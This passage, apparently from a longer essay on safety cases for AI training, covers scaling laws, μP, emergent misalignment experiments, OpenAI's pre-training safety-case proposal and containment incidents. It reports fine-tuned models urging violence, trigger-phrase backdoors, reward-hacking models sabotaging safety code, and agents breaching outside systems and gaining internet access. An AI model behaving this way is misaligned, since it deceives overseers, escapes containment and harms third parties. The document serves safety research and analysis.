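By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the wrongly recommended 37-billion-weight model would have had a loss of 1.978 instead of 1.974. A model of the right size could have reached 1.978 with about 15% less computing. That saving is a lot of money in a large run, but anyone who compared only the two models' losses would have seen almost no difference.

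The figure of 20 tokens per weight is also easy to misuse as a justification. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it only minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget. A developer whose model has to run on a car's computer may have good reason to train a much smaller model on far more data. The best ratio depends on the data too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which a lower ratio was best for higher-quality text.

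### Transferring settings from narrow to wide networks

A scaling law for size and data doesn't give the learning rate, and the best value for a narrow network is often too high for a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) proposes rules, called the maximal update parametrisation or μP, for converting the settings as the width changes.

For example, suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, each of size about 1. One step of the Adam optimiser changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and the unit's output moves by about $n\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the output moves by about 0.26 for 256 inputs and about 4.1 for 4,096 inputs. The larger movement could easily ruin training, but dividing the learning rate by 16 brings it back to about 0.26.

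μP extends this reasoning to every type of layer. As the network gets wider, it holds constant the typical size of each unit's output and the amount by which one training step changes it. The developer searches for good settings on a narrow network and then converts them for the wide one.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. This shows that the transferred settings were good, but showing that they were the best would require repeating the search at full size, which the method is meant to avoid.

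The theory covers only width. In the original experiments, the settings often transferred across depth, batch size and training length as well, but Yang and colleagues did not expect this of settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Later work found more serious problems:

- Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Lazy*, found that the best learning rate shifts with depth under several existing schemes, including μP. They propose another scheme, CompleteP, which corrects for depth and saves 12–34% of the computing compared with the best earlier method.
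- Kosson and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, tested the assumption that weight changes line up with the inputs in the way the theory requires. In realistic language-model training, it held only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay did most of the work of keeping the updates comparable across widths.

The second result is a problem for a developer who wants to cite μP to justify a learning rate. The transfer may work for a different reason from the one in the safety case, and it could then fail if the developer changes the weight decay. I think the developer's own measurements are better support than the theory. If the best converted learning rate is the same at four widths, with depth and weight decay handled as they will be in the final run, the developer has a reasonable case for using it at a fifth. If it drifts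 steadily, the developer at least knows to correct for the drift.

### What an average loss can hide

Even if the extrapolation predicts the large model's loss exactly, an assessor would know little about the model's safety, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in 10,000 belongs to an answer about medicine doses, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.0002, about a twentieth of the difference between the two model sizes above.

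OpenAI has nevertheless suggested using a loss-based measure to regulate the most capable models. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds, using *perplexity* together with other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that different laboratories' values are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity may still help to decide when a model needs closer examination, but it can't replace that examination.

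A well-known experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly without any sign of it in the usual scores. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model (that is, they trained it further on a small, specialised data set). They used 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as recommending violence or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

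Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class. A reviewer who checked only the answers could therefore not have distinguished the harmful insecure-code data set from the harmless one.

The 20% rate comes from eight questions chosen partly because they brought out the effect. On a broader set written in advance, the rate was about 6%. Another language model judged the answers. But either rate would be alarming in a product, and a developer who tested the model only on programming would have missed the problem. In a further version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so tests without that phrase would also have missed the problem.

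Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion weights (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Other models they fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A developer could therefore test a fine-tuning data set on a small model before using it on a large one. Misaligned answers from the small model would be a good reason to reject the data, but their absence would be weaker evidence that the data is safe, because the strength of the effect varied between models. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, for example, it was weaker in the open models they tried than in GPT-4o.

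The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program called a grader sets the reward by scoring the model's attempts at a task. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learnt to cheat, it also did worse on unrelated safety tests. When it was asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated.

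So one line of instructions affected safety more than most of the settings developers record. Few teams would have thought to list it as a design choice, and no scaling law for the loss would have predicted its effect.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training

Reinforcement learning became a practical safety problem for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", where alignment means that a system behaves as its developers intend. Like a scaling law, this approach extrapolates from smaller training runs to larger ones, but nobody has a comparable formula for behaviour.

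OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further. It proposes requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability.

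*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment, but here the developer has to make the argument before the final model exists. The evidence can describe the training procedure, earlier models or the computers used for training, but not the final model.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outline the guidelines. Sorted by what the evidence describes, the main technical ones are:

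| What the developer would do | What the evidence describes |
|---|---|
| Review the training data, both automatically and by hand | Learning algorithm |
| Adjust the graders so that they penalise cheating, and hide the model's written reasoning from them | Learning algorithm |
| Analyse previous runs | Earlier fitted models and how they arose |
| Run alignment tests and worst-case stress tests, and track whether the model recognises that it is in a test | Fitted model at a given stage of training |
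| Isolate the training computers, attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor the model's actions live | Containment |

The first two rows are requirements for training design, and the experiments above support them. If rewarded cheating can spread into other behaviour, the choice of grader needs at least as much justification as the learning rate. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader is meant to preserve a valuable warning for the people monitoring the model, since a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to stop writing it down.

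Several senior people would also review the safety case, and according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for instance as training data for other models. Such tracing matters for any argument from earlier runs, because a fault in one model could otherwise pass unnoticed into the next.

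Previous runs are the most relevant evidence for a new one, but there are few of them. Five comparable runs without a serious incident would still leave a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% on the chance of one in the next run, by the same calculation as for a fleet's software releases. The next run is also usually larger, so even this limit is too low.

In practice, OpenAI seems to rely more on containing a model than on predicting its behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring when it is less sure of a model's alignment. This is sensible, because good containment protects the public even if the team chose its training data badly. But containment can also fail. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*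 reports that on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### What outside researchers say

thezvi considers the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the reliance on listing risks, since a list can't cover a risk that nobody has thought of. He also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. This would give developers more data. Attempts are likely to be more common than successes, so a team could learn from them about its training procedure before anyone was harmed.

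Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI wrongly assumes reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks, as an aviation regulator probably would, that a developer should first guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of doing so is the developer's problem.

A safety case is also more convincing if someone outside the company can check it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four research organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims, the first being that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo will get selected models, intermediate versions from training, relevant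 training data and records of changes to the training. Its assessment is the closest thing in the programme to an independent check of a learning algorithm, because it covers what training rewarded as well as how the model behaves.

Critics think the access is too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. METR, one of the four groups, had earlier recommended access comparable to an employee's, including access to the training code (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

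Without the training code, assessors, like buyers of a finished model, can't rerun training with a different grader or data set to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Reinforcement learning in aviation

EASA is taking the opposite approach to reinforcement learning, setting detailed objectives before it grants approvals. It plans a consolidation phase after the consultation on Proposed Issue 03, so the details may still change. If the draft's objectives for training follow those of Issue 02, applicants would have to explain the reward much as LM-02 requires them to explain the loss function. An applicant who rewards a drone for short flights, for example, would have to explain how this relates to keeping a safe distance from other aircraft, and show that the drone can't score well by flying too close to them.

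An applicant who trains a small flight-control network in a simulator can often repeat the training many times with different seeds and rewards. The applicant can then test the choice of algorithm and settings directly, instead of extrapolating from smaller models as the developer of a large language model often does. The applicant still needs evidence that the simulator resembles real flight.

Large models, which are impractical to train repeatedly, are also starting to be used in vehicles and drones. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that good benchmark results for such a model do not show that the whole system will behave safely. They would let the model help interpret a scene or propose a plan, but not control the vehicle directly. During operation, a monitor watches the learned controller, and a simpler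 controller with verified properties takes over if something goes wrong.

With this design, a poor choice of training data might make the simpler controller take over more often, which would be inconvenient but not necessarily dangerous. The developer would then need less evidence about how the large model learnt and more evidence that the monitor can detect problems in time.
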